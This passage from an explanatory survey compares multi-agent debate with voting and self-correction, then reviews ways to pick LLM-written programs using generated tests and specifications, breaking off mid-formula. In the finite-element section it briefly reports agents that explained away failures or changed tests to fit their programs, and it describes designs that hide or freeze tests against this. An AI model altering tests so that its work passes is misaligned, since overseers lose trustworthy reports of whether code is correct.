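Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent gives each of the $K$ possible answers a positive weight, $\alpha_1, \ldots, \alpha_K$, where answer 1 is the correct one. To respond, it draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with those weights, and then picks an answer at random according to the probabilities. Averaged over both steps, its chance of being right is

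$$p = \frac{\alpha_1}{\alpha_1 + \cdots + \alpha_K}.$$

The agent then reads $n$ answers, including its own, and adds 1 to the weight of an answer each time it appears. Let $S$ be the total weight beforehand, so that the correct answer has weight $Sp$. If the agents who gave the $n$ answers also have an average chance $p$ of being right, then $np$ of the answers are correct on average. The expected new belief is

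$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = \frac{Sp + np}{S + n} = p.$$

The belief is therefore a martingale, meaning its expected next value equals its current one. Suppose five identical agents each give the correct answer a weight of 3 and a single wrong answer a weight of 2, so each is right 60 percent of the time. If all five answer correctly, their belief in the correct answer rises to 80 percent. If only one does, it falls to 40 percent. Averaged over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, the new belief is still 60 percent.

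Debate can make the vote less accurate even though each agent's chance of being right stays the same, because the agents become more likely to be wrong together. Before the debate, a majority of these five agents is right 68.3 percent of the time. After one round, all five have the same updated belief, which depends on the first answers they happened to give, and a majority is right only 66.7 percent of the time.

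The theorem requires each agent to have the same belief, on average, as the agents it reads. Identical agents who all read one another meet this condition, but it may fail when agents differ in ability, or when identical agents are connected in some sparse layouts, such as a ring. For a fully connected team of unequal agents, Choi and colleagues prove the weaker result that the team's pooled belief is a martingale if every agent starts with the same total weight.

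The model also leaves out the arguments agents give for their answers. An agent only counts answers, so a correct proof and a lucky guess that reach the same answer each add 1 to that answer's weight. If real agents can recognise a better argument, their beliefs should drift towards the truth, and the theorem does not apply to them. The theorem shows only that seeing other agents' answers is not enough to make an agent more accurate.

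Choi and colleagues therefore checked whether the average agent's accuracy stays level during real debates. It nearly did on most benchmarks. Qwen's accuracy on HellaSwag, for example, went from 79.0 percent in round 1 to 78.7 percent in round 5. On formal logic it fell from 49.4 to 40.5 percent, which looks more like a steady decline than random movement around a constant. The figures also appear to start after the first exchange. Single Qwen agents got 81.4 percent on arithmetic, but debating agents were already down to 54.0 percent in round 1, so much of the loss may have happened before accuracy levelled off.

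If ordinary debate does not pull agents towards the truth, a designer can try to add such a pull. Choi and colleagues tested three changes:

- An agent that has given the correct answer keeps it for the rest of the debate. This requires knowing the answer, so it only shows how much there is to gain.
- An agent whose answer matched the previous round's majority keeps that answer.
- An agent adopts the previous majority's answer with 30 percent probability and otherwise responds as usual.

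With the first change, five rounds of full debate averaged 82.9 percent for Qwen. The second and third changes can work in practice, and both raised the two-round average to 76.3 percent. That is two or three points better than ordinary debate, but none of the practical variants tested averaged higher than the 76.9 percent from voting without debate.

### Voting compared with talking until the agents agree

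A team can also keep talking until enough of its members agree. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared seven decision rules using three agents with automatically generated expert personas. Under the three consensus rules, each agent says whether it agrees with the previous message, and the discussion ends when more than half, more than two thirds, or all of them agree. Under the four voting rules, the agents talk for three rounds and then vote on their final answers. Depending on the rule, each agent casts one vote, ranks the answers, divides up to 25 points among them, or approves as many as it likes.

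The voting averages below exclude the approval rule, which mostly failed. Agents tended to approve everything, and 59 percent of discussions on one benchmark reached the five-round limit without a winner. "One agent" means a single agent that reasons step by step. Scores are the percentage of correct answers, except for SQuAD 2.0, which uses F1, a measure of overlap with the reference answer.

| | One agent, 8B | Voting, 8B | Consensus, 8B | One agent, 70B | Voting, 70B | Consensus, 70B |
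|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 | 60.8 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 68.0 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA (multistep questions) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 78.2 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 | 66.8 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

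Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge tasks (the first three rows) and voting for reasoning tasks (the last three), based on the results for Llama 3 8B. They suggest that consensus makes several agents check the same fact, while voting preserves several lines of reasoning.

Results with the larger model support this advice much less. Voting's 26-point lead on MuSR disappears with Llama 3 70B, because the larger model follows the instructions in the consensus discussions, which the 8B model failed to do. The clear difference that remains is on SQuAD 2.0, where voting does better overall but consensus does better on questions that have no answer in the text. With the larger model, a single agent also beats the averages for both voting and consensus teams on four of the six benchmarks.

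Kaesberg and colleagues changed only the decision rule, but the rule also affected how long the agents talked. Voting teams averaged 3.38 rounds and consensus teams averaged 1.42, so the amount of discussion may explain some of the difference in their results.

On StrategyQA, the researchers varied the number of rounds and the number of agents separately, each from one to ten. Accuracy rose slightly with more agents and fell slightly with more rounds. Usually, one agent proposes an answer and the rest tend to refine it. Having every agent draft its own answer first raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points on average. Letting agents see only each other's solutions from the previous round, without discussion, raised it by 7.4 points under the voting rules. Telling agents to be more critical made their answers about as varied as restricting communication did, but raised accuracy by only 1.1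 points, since varied answers help only if enough of them are right.

### Debate compared with a second attempt

An agent in a debate also gets another chance at the problem, and its answer might have improved without hearing from other agents. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested this in *The Cost of Consensus* with teams of ten identical agents. All ten answered independently in the first round and revised their answers in two more rounds. A program then chose the most common answer.

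In the debate condition, each agent saw its own previous answer and the answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning of its nine peers. In the self-correction condition, each agent got the same kind of revision prompt with only its own previous answer. The ten agents in this condition also voted, so it differed from debate only in having no discussion. In a third condition, each agent saw reasoning that its peers had written about unrelated problems, which made the prompt longer without adding information about the question.

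The questions came from GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in school word problems with larger and more unusual ones, and from difficult MMLU subjects such as college physics. The table gives the percentage correct after the third round.

| | Debate | Unrelated messages | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
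| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Self-correction beat debate in all six rows, though the two differences for Llama were not statistically significant. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), mostly because every agent read nine other answers. Messages about other problems did no worse than relevant ones in five of the six rows. Those messages were coherent solutions to similar problems, so they may have contained useful methods.

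A second attempt can itself improve accuracy a great deal. On GSM-Hard, at least one of the ten Qwen agents had the right answer in the first round for only 39.7 percent of problems, so no method of choosing among those answers could have scored higher. After two revisions, the team scored 58.8 percent with debate and 61.0 percent without it. This qualifies Choi and colleagues' conclusion that voting accounts for essentially all of the gains, because here revision helped even though discussion did not. Revision may have helped partly because the first prompt limited agents to four lines and the revision prompt dropped that limit.

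Ministral's results on GSM-Hard show the most damage from discussion. Its agents abandoned a correct answer 70 percent of the time during debate. In 100 cases, self-correction succeeded and debate failed. In 96 of them, at least one agent had started with the right answer, and in 56, a majority had.

Bertalanič and Fortuna report that Qwen agents on MMLU-Hard adopted the most common peer answer up to 85.5 percent of the time, which they call sycophantic conformity. But 87.2 percent of those agents already agreed with their team's most common answer before seeing any peers' answers, so this rate may largely reflect that initial agreement. Agreement then rose to 90.1 percent with debate and fell to 81.7 percent with self-correction, which is better evidence of conformity.

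They also blame debate for cases in which some agent had the right answer but the team's vote was wrong. On MMLU-Hard, however, such cases were more common with self-correction than with debate for all three models. For Llama, the share of questions that at least one agent got right exceeded the share that the vote got right by 41.7 percentage points with self-correction and 24.3 with debate. Ten agents who disagree about a four-option question will often include one who is right by luck.

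The advantage of self-correction also depended on the settings. When Bertalanič and Fortuna made Qwen's answers more random by raising its sampling temperature from 0.4 to 0.7, debate scored 61.7 percent on MMLU-Hard and self-correction scored 60.0 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. In an earlier run with a limit of 350 tokens per answer, Ministral's debating agents hit the limit so often that 82.2 percent of their final outputs were unreadable. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens cut the gap between debate and self-correction from 26.3 points to 3.3.

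### Small and older models

The main results of all three comparisons come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Models this small are more likely to misread a long prompt or fail to follow the required format. In Kaesberg and colleagues' murder mysteries, such failures created a 26-point difference unrelated to the decision rule. The sizes of the gains and losses above are therefore poor guides to how a current model would perform.

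The few tests on larger models mostly found small differences between voting and debate. Choi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, where voting scored 94.3 percent and the best debate 94.0, and on HellaSwag, where both scored 86.7. They also tested three GPT-4 agents on four benchmarks. After one round, debate was 0.7 percentage points better than voting on CommonsenseQA, no different on HellaSwag, and slightly worse on the other two. When most first answers are correct, neither method can fix much. In a preliminary test, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that Qwen2.5-32B matched the most common peer answer 95.4 percent of the time, so a larger model is not necessarily less likely to go along with its peers.

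None of the three comparisons tested reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Such models might be better at recognising a sound argument, an ability the martingale model leaves out. They might also gain less from discussion because they already check their own work. A debate between stronger models should still have to beat both controls used in these experiments, a vote on the first answers and an equal number of private revisions.

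### When agreement does not last

Agents that debate have to decide when to stop. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents answer a mathematics problem with 17, 17 and 13, and the correct answer is 13. If the program stops at the first majority, it returns 17. But when the agents exchange their reasoning, the first one finds an error in its work and changes its answer, so the next round gives 13, 17 and 13, a majority for the correct answer.

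In ordinary distributed computing, a set of servers can agree on a value and treat it as permanent. Language-model agents may change their minds whenever they read something new. Ruan and colleagues therefore stop only when at least $\alpha$ agents have supported the same answer for $\beta$ rounds in a row. With three agents and both numbers set to 2, the example runs as follows:

| Round | Answers | Answer with two votes | Rounds in a row |
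|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17, 17, 13 | 17 | 1 |
| 2 | 13, 17, 13 | 13 | 1 |
| 3 | 13 from at least two agents | 13 | 2, so stop |

The program also cancels agents that are still working once their answers can no longer change the result, which matters when some models are slow. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the slowest of three commercial models took 370.6 seconds per round and the fastest took 5.8 seconds.

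On GSM8K, stopping at the first majority gave 85 percent accuracy, and requiring two rounds of agreement gave about 98 percent. Requiring three or four rounds took longer and did not improve accuracy. Across four benchmarks, the stopping rule came within 2.5 percentage points of a system that waited for every agent and ran a fixed number of rounds, and it cut average waiting time by a factor of 1.2 to 20. These experiments included newer models than the three comparisons above, but they tested when to end a debate and did not compare debate with a vote on first answers.

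Ruan and colleagues also prove that answers never get worse from round to round, assuming that an agent that reads several solutions always produces one at least as good as the best of them. Their own test does not support that assumption. When Llama 3.1 8B read solutions by the stronger DeepSeek-R1, its accuracy on AIME problems rose from 3 to 54.4 percent. DeepSeek-R1 had started at 70 percent, so Llama must have failed to match some of the correct solutions it read. The Ministral agents that gave up 70 percent of their correct answers violate the assumption more severely.

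Without that assumption, the rule tests only whether an answer persists. If nobody in the example had noticed the mistake, 17 would have kept its two votes for a second round and the program would have returned it. Requiring a longer run of agreement can't correct an error that the agents share.

### When the minority is right

Some wrong majorities might be recognisable from how the debate went. He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, looked for such signs in debates between three small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. They assigned the models the roles of rigorous auditor, balanced analyst and intuitive challenger. Each model answered alone and then debated for two rounds, in which it had to say whether it had changed its position and why.

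Of 1,754 questions from six benchmarks, 686 ended in a two-to-one split. The lone agent was right in 175 of those, or about a quarter. Majority voting got 74.3 percent of all questions right, and siding with the lone agent in only those 175 cases would have raised this to 84.3 percent. Siding with the lone agent in every split would have lost nearly three questions for each one it gained.

He and colleagues trained LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees, to estimate the chance that the minority was right. It used 22 features of each debate, such as whether the minority kept its position, which side introduced new arguments and how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning. Eight of these came from GPT-4o, which rated the quality of the arguments without being told the correct answer. The system, Minority Sentinel, overturned the majority's answer only when the estimate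 passed a threshold.

It overturned 48 majority answers, 39 of them rightly and 9 wrongly. This net gain of 30 questions raised overall accuracy by 1.71 percentage points, out of a possible 10 points. When GPT-4o read the full debates and chose the answers itself, it made 70 correct changes and 94 wrong ones, which lowered accuracy by 1.37 points.

He et al. attribute GPT-4o's failure to blind spots that it shares with the debating models. Their numbers also fit a simpler explanation, that GPT-4o was too willing to change answers. About 43 percent of its changes were right, compared with 25.5 percent if it had picked splits at random, so it had some ability to recognise a correct minority. The classifier changed less than a third as many answers because its threshold kept it from acting on weak evidence. A judge with a similar threshold might have done better.

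The gain is also uncertain because He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions on which they measured the gain. The best single threshold for all six benchmarks produced a gain of 1.08 points. One benchmark had only 33 splits, and they acknowledge that its threshold may have succeeded by luck. A team using the method on a new kind of question would first need a set of debates with known answers.

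### What discussion does to roles

Discussion can reduce the variety of judgements that agents with different roles are meant to bring to a vote. Kaesberg and colleagues gave their agents personas with different kinds of expertise, but observed that the agents often just improved the first agent's answer instead of proposing ideas from their own fields.

An agent can be right to go along with another agent, since its role may have led it to overlook something that the other agent noticed. But a vote after such a discussion may no longer combine distinct points of view, even if each agent keeps its original job title.

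Choi and colleagues got mixed results when they gave agents different roles. Their GSM8K team consisted of a general assistant, a mathematician, a lawyer, an economist and a programmer. Voting on the first answers got 93.7 percent, and the best form of debate got 89.0 percent. On the medical questions, a team that included a doctor and a psychologist got 82.4 percent by voting and 84.2 percent after full debate. The difference was five questions out of 272, though several other forms of debate also did slightly better than voting.

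A system can record every agent's answer before the discussion starts, as He and colleagues did. It can then compare the votes from before and after the discussion to find which agents changed their answers.

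## Experiments that run the code: programs and tests as checks on each other

When language models write both the programs and the tests, either could be wrong. Researchers have devised rules for picking a program or discarding bad tests, based on which of several programs pass which of several tests.

### A table of programs against tests

Suppose agents have written five versions of the trimmed-mean function from the first example. Programs A, B and C are correct. D and E are based on the earlier tester's misreading, so they drop every copy of the highest and lowest scores. Other agents have written six tests, and the last two are based on the same misreading.

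| Test | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[1, 2, 3]` gives 2 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| `[10, 0, 4, 6]` gives 5 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| `[7, 9]` gives 0 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| `[2, 2, 5, 8]` gives 3.5 | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| `[1, 1, 4, 9, 9]` gives 4 | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| `[0, 5, 7, 7]` gives 5 | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

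From the passes and failures alone, a script can identify that A, B and C behave alike and that D and E behave alike, but it can't directly determine which group is correct. The first three tests don't help, since every program passes them.

Two simple rules give different results for this table. Choosing from the largest group, the three programs that agree, gives a correct program. Choosing the program that passes the most tests gives D or E, which are incorrect but pass five tests, while the correct programs pass four.

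### CodeT: programs multiplied by tests

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, combined the two rules. They asked one model for many programs and then asked the same model for tests. The second prompt gave the function's header with an empty body, a comment about checking the function, and the word `assert` for the model to continue. They also removed any worked examples from the problem description, so that the model couldn't copy them into its tests. CodeT then takes four steps:

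1. Run every program on every test.
2. Group the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
3. Score each group by multiplying its number of programs by the number of tests they pass.
4. Return any program from the group with the highest score.

In the table above, the correct group scores 3 × 4 = 12 and the wrong group scores 2 × 5 = 10, so CodeT returns a correct program. If the model writes one more program, F, with the same misreading as D and E, the wrong group scores 3 × 5 = 15 and CodeT returns a wrong program.

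The method assumes that the model produces programs and tests independently of one another, and that incorrect programs are usually incorrect in different ways, so they rarely pass the same tests by chance. A shared misreading of the problem breaks both assumptions, because it makes wrong programs agree with each other and with wrong tests. Such correlated errors also limit ordinary voting, but here they can affect the tests as well as the programs.

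With 100 programs per problem from OpenAI's code-davinci-002, CodeT raised accuracy from 47.0 to 65.8 percent on HumanEval, from 58.1 to 67.7 percent on MBPP, and from 0.7 to 2.1 percent on a set of competition problems. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tried a method from DeepMind's AlphaCode, which groups programs by their outputs and chooses the largest group. It reached 55.1 percent on HumanEval, so using the tests' expected answers added another 10.7 points. At least one of the 100 programs was correct for 92.1 percent of the problems, so a better rule for choosing among them could raise accuracy much further.

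### Specifications as a third kind of output

A test gives the expected answer for one input, while a specification states a property that should hold for every valid input. A script can check that property without being given the right answer. For the trimmed mean of a list of $n \ge 3$ scores, the result multiplied by $n-2$ should equal the sum of the scores minus the highest and the lowest. On `[1, 1, 4, 9, 9]`, program D returns 4. It fails because 4 × 3 is 12 and the specification requires 14. The same check shows that the test expecting 4 is wrong, without running any of the programs.

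Huang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Large Language Models in Coding Through Multi-Perspective Self-Consistency*, asked a model for all three kinds of output. Each specification consisted of two Python functions, one that decides whether an input is valid and one that checks the result. They objected that methods like CodeT trust the tests more than the programs, although the same model wrote both. Their method treats every program, specification and test as a point on a graph and links points of different kinds:

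- A program and a test have a link of weight 1 if the program passes the test, and 0 if it fails.
- A specification and a test have a link of weight 1 if the test's input and expected answer satisfy the specification.
- The link between a program and a specification has a weight equal to the share of inputs on which the program satisfies the specification.

The method then gives each point $i$ a score $f_i$ by minimising

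$$\alpha \sum_{(i,j)} w_{ij}(f_i-f_j)^2 + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_i (f_i-\varphi_i)^2,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight of a link and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pulls the scores of linked points together, on the assumption that outputs that fit each other are either both correct or both incorrect. The second keeps each score near a starting value $\varphi_i$. In one version, that value depends on how many outputs of the same kind behave identically and how many outputs of the other kinds agree with them.

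With GPT-3.5-Turbo, that version solved 83.4 percent of HumanEval, compared with 68.4 percent for a single program and 78.1 percent for CodeT. CodeT used 500 tests per problem, while the graph method used 100. When every point had the same starting value, the graph method solved only 74.2 percent, so the links between the three kinds of output were not enough to beat CodeT. Using starting values that reward large groups, much as CodeT does, raised its score above CodeT's. The comparison with CodeT changed both the outputs and the scoring, so it doesn't show how much the specifications contributed.

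### A Bayesian rule for the same table

Multiplying programs by tests is a rule of thumb. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *B⁴*, asked what the best possible rule would be. Their answer is to consider every way of labelling the programs and tests as correct or incorrect, and to choose the labelling that the table makes most probable. They need three assumptions to calculate this:

- All correct programs pass the same tests, and a test is correct exactly when the correct programs pass it.
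- Whether a program is correct is independent of whether a test is correct.
- Each result in the table depends only on whether that program and that test are correct.

With 100 programs and 100 tests there are $2^{200}$ possible labellings, but under the first assumption the correct programs must all belong to one group. The method therefore only has to compare the groups CodeT would form, supposing each in turn to be the correct one.

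Four rates remain unknown: the share of programs that are correct, the share of tests that are correct, how often wrong programs pass correct tests, and how often wrong programs pass wrong tests. B⁴ averages over all possible values of each rate. Each average comes out as a Beta function, $B(a,b)=\int_0^1 t^{a-1}(1-t)^{b-1}\,dt$, and the score is the product of four of them:

$$B(p_1+1,\,f_1+1)\; B(p_0+1,\,f_0+\beta)\; B(x+\alpha,\,\bar{x}+1)\; B(y+\alpha,\,\bar{y}+1).$$

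Here $p_1$ and $f_1$ count the passes and failures of the supposedly wrong programs on the supposedly correct tests, and $p_0$ and $f_0$ count them on the supposedly wrong tests. Under this supposition, $x$ programs are correct and $\bar{x}$ are wrong, and $y$ tests are correct and $\bar{y}$ are wrong. A large $\beta$ corresponds to the belief that wrong programs seldom pass wrong tests, a pattern that Chen, Hong and colleagues observed on HumanEval. A large $\alpha$ favours bigger groups, as CodeT does.

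With both settings at 10, the correct group in the trimmed-mean table scores about 52 times as high as the wrong one. With program F in the table, the wrong group scores seven times as high as the correct one. The Bayesian rule fails at the same point as CodeT because its assumptions rule out a shared misreading. Chen, Hong and colleagues acknowledge that wrong programs may pass wrong tests more often when a model misinterprets a problem.

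They also worked out when the simpler rules fail. Picking the program that passes the most tests works if there are enough correct tests, but it gets worse as wrong programs accumulate, because one of them eventually passes more tests than the correct programs. CodeT improves with more programs only if correct ones are common enough. Suppose 40 percent of programs are correct and pass four tests, while 35 percent share a misreading and pass five. The correct group scores 0.40 × 4 = 1.6 and the wrong group scores 0.35 × 5 = 1.75, so CodeT becomes more likely to choose a wrong program as the model writes more of them.

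On three benchmarks, B⁴ beat CodeT by an average of 6.1 to 7.5 percent in relative terms, depending on its settings. On problems where fewer than half the programs were correct, the lead was 10.1 to 12.0 percent. These averages exclude problems where the programs were all right or all wrong, since every selection rule does equally well on those. For one older model, choosing the program that passed the most tests gave 28.6 percent accuracy on HumanEval, worse than the 32.5 percent from choosing at random.

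### What these rules have in common

All these rules estimate the chance that a program is correct. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) shows that there are two basic ways to do this. One is to take the share of the model's programs that behave like this one, and the other is to take the share of the model's tests that this program passes. The AlphaCode method uses the first, counting passed tests uses the second, and CodeT multiplies the two.

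They also distinguish hard from soft agreement. Under hard agreement, two programs count as alike only if they have the same result on every test, so a single odd test can split a group of otherwise identical programs. Soft agreement scores two programs by the share of tests on which their results match. Menet and colleagues prove that, with $m$ sets of tests, the soft estimate has a signal-to-noise ratio at least $m^2$ times that of the hard estimate.

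In the experiments, each model wrote ten programs and ten sets of tests per problem. On a quantum-programming benchmark, picking one of GPT-OSS-120B's programs at random gave 42.0 percent accuracy. Hard agreement among programs gave 47.7 percent, CodeT gave 51.3 percent, and both a soft version of CodeT and counting passed tests gave 54.1 percent. On a benchmark of harder tasks that use many software libraries, the same model's accuracy rose only from 37.2 percent with random picking to 37.3 percent with CodeT and 38.2 percent with the soft version.

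Counting passed tests also did better than B⁴ in these experiments, which seems to contradict the earlier results. One possible reason is that newer models write better tests. Another is that these experiments used only ten programs per problem instead of 50 or 100, and counting passed tests works best when there are few wrong programs to choose from.

The table can also be used to check the tests against the programs. Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Meets Verification*, found that only 35 to 51 percent of the tests that one of Google's Gemma models wrote for a difficult benchmark were valid. Their method first has the model write test scenarios without expected answers, then fills in each answer several times and keeps the most common one. It groups the programs as CodeT does, but scores each group by its number of tests multiplied by the square root of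 its number of programs. It then treats the winning program as the reference and discards any test that program fails. The full method raised the share of valid tests by up to 39 percent over the baselines.

If the winning program is wrong, this procedure throws out the tests that would have revealed it. That happens in the trimmed-mean example even before program F arrives, because 4√3 is slightly less than 5√2. The procedure keeps both wrong tests and discards the only one that D and E fail. Here is how each rule scores the two groups:

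| Rule | Correct group | Misreading | Correct group, with F | Misreading, with F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of programs | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Number of tests passed | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| CodeT | 12 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| CodeT with soft agreement | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Tests × √programs | 6.9 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 8.7 |
| B⁴, as a ratio | 52 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

One invented example can't show which rule is best. But with F in the table, none of the rules ranks the correct group above the other, because the two groups are the same size and more tests fit only the misreading than fit only the correct reading. A more complex formula can't fix this without evidence from outside the table.

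### Comparing programs without generated tests

*Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids bad tests by comparing programs without generating any tests. It groups the programs using symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and uses a solver to search for a value on which two programs behave differently. In one example, the solver found that the list `[0, 0, -1]` makes one program return 0 and another return 1, so the two went into different groups. If the solver finds no such input within its time limit, the two programs are treated as equivalent. Once the programs are grouped, the method returns one from the largest group.

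The method first discards programs that fail the public examples, the sample inputs and answers that come with the problem. The table shows average accuracy for seven models with 4 to 20 billion parameters, each writing ten programs per problem. HumanEval+ is HumanEval with more thorough official tests, and LiveCodeBench contains recent competition problems.

| | One program | CodeT | Symbolic, without public examples | Symbolic, with public examples | At least one of ten correct |
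|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 75.4 | 79.3 | 78.2 | 82.6 | 87.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 56.5 | 61.1 | 60.7 | 64.7 | 70.4 |

The full method beats CodeT by 3.3 and 3.6 points, but removing the public examples lowers its scores by 4.4 and 4.0 points, which puts it slightly behind CodeT. CodeT did not use the public examples to discard programs, so the comparison doesn't show that symbolic grouping selects programs better than generated tests do. A few trustworthy examples are valuable, though. Without them, the cases in which the largest group was mostly wrong rose from 35 to 64 on HumanEval+ and from 78 to 151 on LiveCodeBench. In the trimmed-mean example, a single public example with a tied lowest score would remove D, E and F.

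However, the symbolic method takes less compute. With ten programs per problem, it took an average of about 21 minutes to run on HumanEval+ using a desktop processor. Writing the tests for CodeT took about three hours on a data-centre GPU.

### A tester that controls submission

The methods described so far choose among finished programs. In a team of agents, the tester usually checks one program at a time and the coder revises it. The team has to decide what each agent may see and who can declare the work finished.

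*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) studied this with finite element programs, which engineers use to calculate how structures bend or vibrate by dividing them into small pieces. The study first examined 249 runs in which a single agent tested its own program but the program it submitted was wrong. In 73.1 percent, the tests left out relevant conditions, such as irregular shapes. In 70.3 percent, the agent relied on general checks that many wrong programs would also pass. In 28.5 percent, the tests shared an error or an unchecked assumption with the program. For example, one agent misinterpreted a property of the material both in its program and when calculating the expected results. The program passed the agent's own tests but failed four of the five official checks. In 12 percent, the agent explained away a failure or changed the test to fit the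 program. Language models assigned these categories and often disagreed at first, so the percentages are approximate.

Hamdi and colleagues then split the work between two agents that both see the task description but have separate conversations. The coder can run its own program up to three times before it must hand over a version. The tester receives a compiled copy that it can run but not read, and it writes tests from the task description. The coder gets written feedback and the names of the failed tests, but not the tests themselves, so it can't tailor the program to them. The tester reruns its tests on each new version, though it can also rewrite or delete them. Only the tester can submit the program, and only if it has at least one test and all its tests pass.

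The experiment used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in both roles, with five attempts at each of 17 tasks. The last column shows an estimate of how often three attempts at the same task would all succeed.

| | Attempts correct | All three attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Astra alone, one response | 82.4% | 68.8% |
| Fable alone, one response | 87.1% | 79.4% |
| Fable codes, Astra tests | 88.2% | 84.7% |
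| Astra codes, Fable tests | 92.9% | 88.8% |

The chance that at least one of three attempts would succeed was 97.6 percent with Fable as the tester and 91.8 percent with Astra. In one run, Fable's first program matched a known solution almost exactly, but Astra found failures when it tried other shapes and loads. Its feedback led Fable to correct one formula. A further test moved the whole edge of the object by the same amount, which should shift the interior too. The program failed this test, and Fable traced the failure to a second error. The final program passed all 27 of Astra's tests and the official checks.

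These results can't show how much of the gain came from having a second agent. When Astra and Fable worked alone, they wrote each program in one response and couldn't run it. Another model, Claude Opus 5, rose from 65.9 to 77.1 percent on the last measure just from being able to run and revise its own code. The pairs also used more computation. Hamdi and colleagues describe the experiment as exploratory.

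The better pairing is surprising because Astra wrote much better tests in a separate trial, where 82.6 percent of its tests accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones, compared with 49.9 percent of Fable's. A tester that can run the program and revise its tests may need different skills from one that writes them in a single response. Or the difference between the pairs may be chance, since it is only six failures against ten in 85 attempts.

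### Tests that the coder cannot change

A stricter design settles the test before the repair begins. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problem reports from open-source projects. A test agent reads the report and the faulty code, and writes a test without seeing any attempted repair. A script accepts the first test that runs properly and fails on the faulty code, then freezes it. A separate repair agent edits the program, gets the test's output after each attempt, and can revise its work up to five times. If the program passes the test, the script submits the repair. The repair agent can also submit a program that fails if it concludes that the test is wrong.

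Both agents use the same small open model, Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B. The researchers also trained a separate copy for each role. They rewarded the test agent for writing tests that passed on the official repair and distinguished correct repairs from incorrect ones.

| Repair agent | Source of the tests | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | No tests | 61.2% |
| Untrained | Untrained test agent | 57.3% |
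| Untrained | GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model | 65.3% |
| Trained | No tests | 68.3% |
| Trained | Trained test agent | 72.6% |

Adding a test agent made the untrained repair agent worse. Only 22.2 percent of the untrained test agent's attempts produced a test that failed on the faulty code and passed on the official repair. The script can't filter out the rest, because a test with the wrong expected answer also fails on faulty code. Training raised the figure to 62.2 percent, and the tests then helped. Of the 11.4-point total gain, 7.1 points came from training the repair agent and 4.3 from adding the trained test agent. The full system also used more computation than the agent without tests.

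Freezing the test stops the repair agent from weakening it, but also stops anyone from correcting it. The finite-element tester could fix a bad test, but it could also delete a good one. Neither design guarantees that the two agents make different mistakes. Tao and colleagues say that their agents are independent only in what they see and what they can edit, and that both can still misunderstand the report in the same way.

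### A reviewer reduced to advice

Some agent teams have a reviewer that reads the code as well as an evaluator that runs it. Deekshith and colleagues made the ExecuGraph reviewer advisory after it suppressed correct code, though they don't report how often that happened. When they later removed the reviewer to measure its contribution, the team still solved 76.7 percent of 30 textbook programming problems, the same as with it. But in the published procedure, the agent that writes the code never receives the review. It gets only the problem, the plan and the error messages from the last run, so removing the reviewer could hardly have changed the result, and the test doesn't show that reviews are useless.

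The reviewer also had little to add because each problem came with reliable tests and an unambiguous description, so running the code was almost always enough to check a solution. Under those conditions, even the whole team had no clear advantage over a single agent that could retry after a failed run. The single agent solved about 83 percent of the problems and the team 76.7 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The single agent used about 500 tokens per problem and the team about 3,700.

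### What running the code cannot settle

When a request has more than one reasonable meaning, running the code shows what a program does but not which meaning the user intended. Menet and colleagues express this limit mathematically for a model that writes programs and tests, sees the results and tries again. They assume that it chooses each attempt with the probability that the attempt is the best one, given what it has seen. Over $T$ rounds, its total expected shortfall from the ideal solution is at most

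$$c\sqrt{T\,\Gamma_T} + T\Delta,$$

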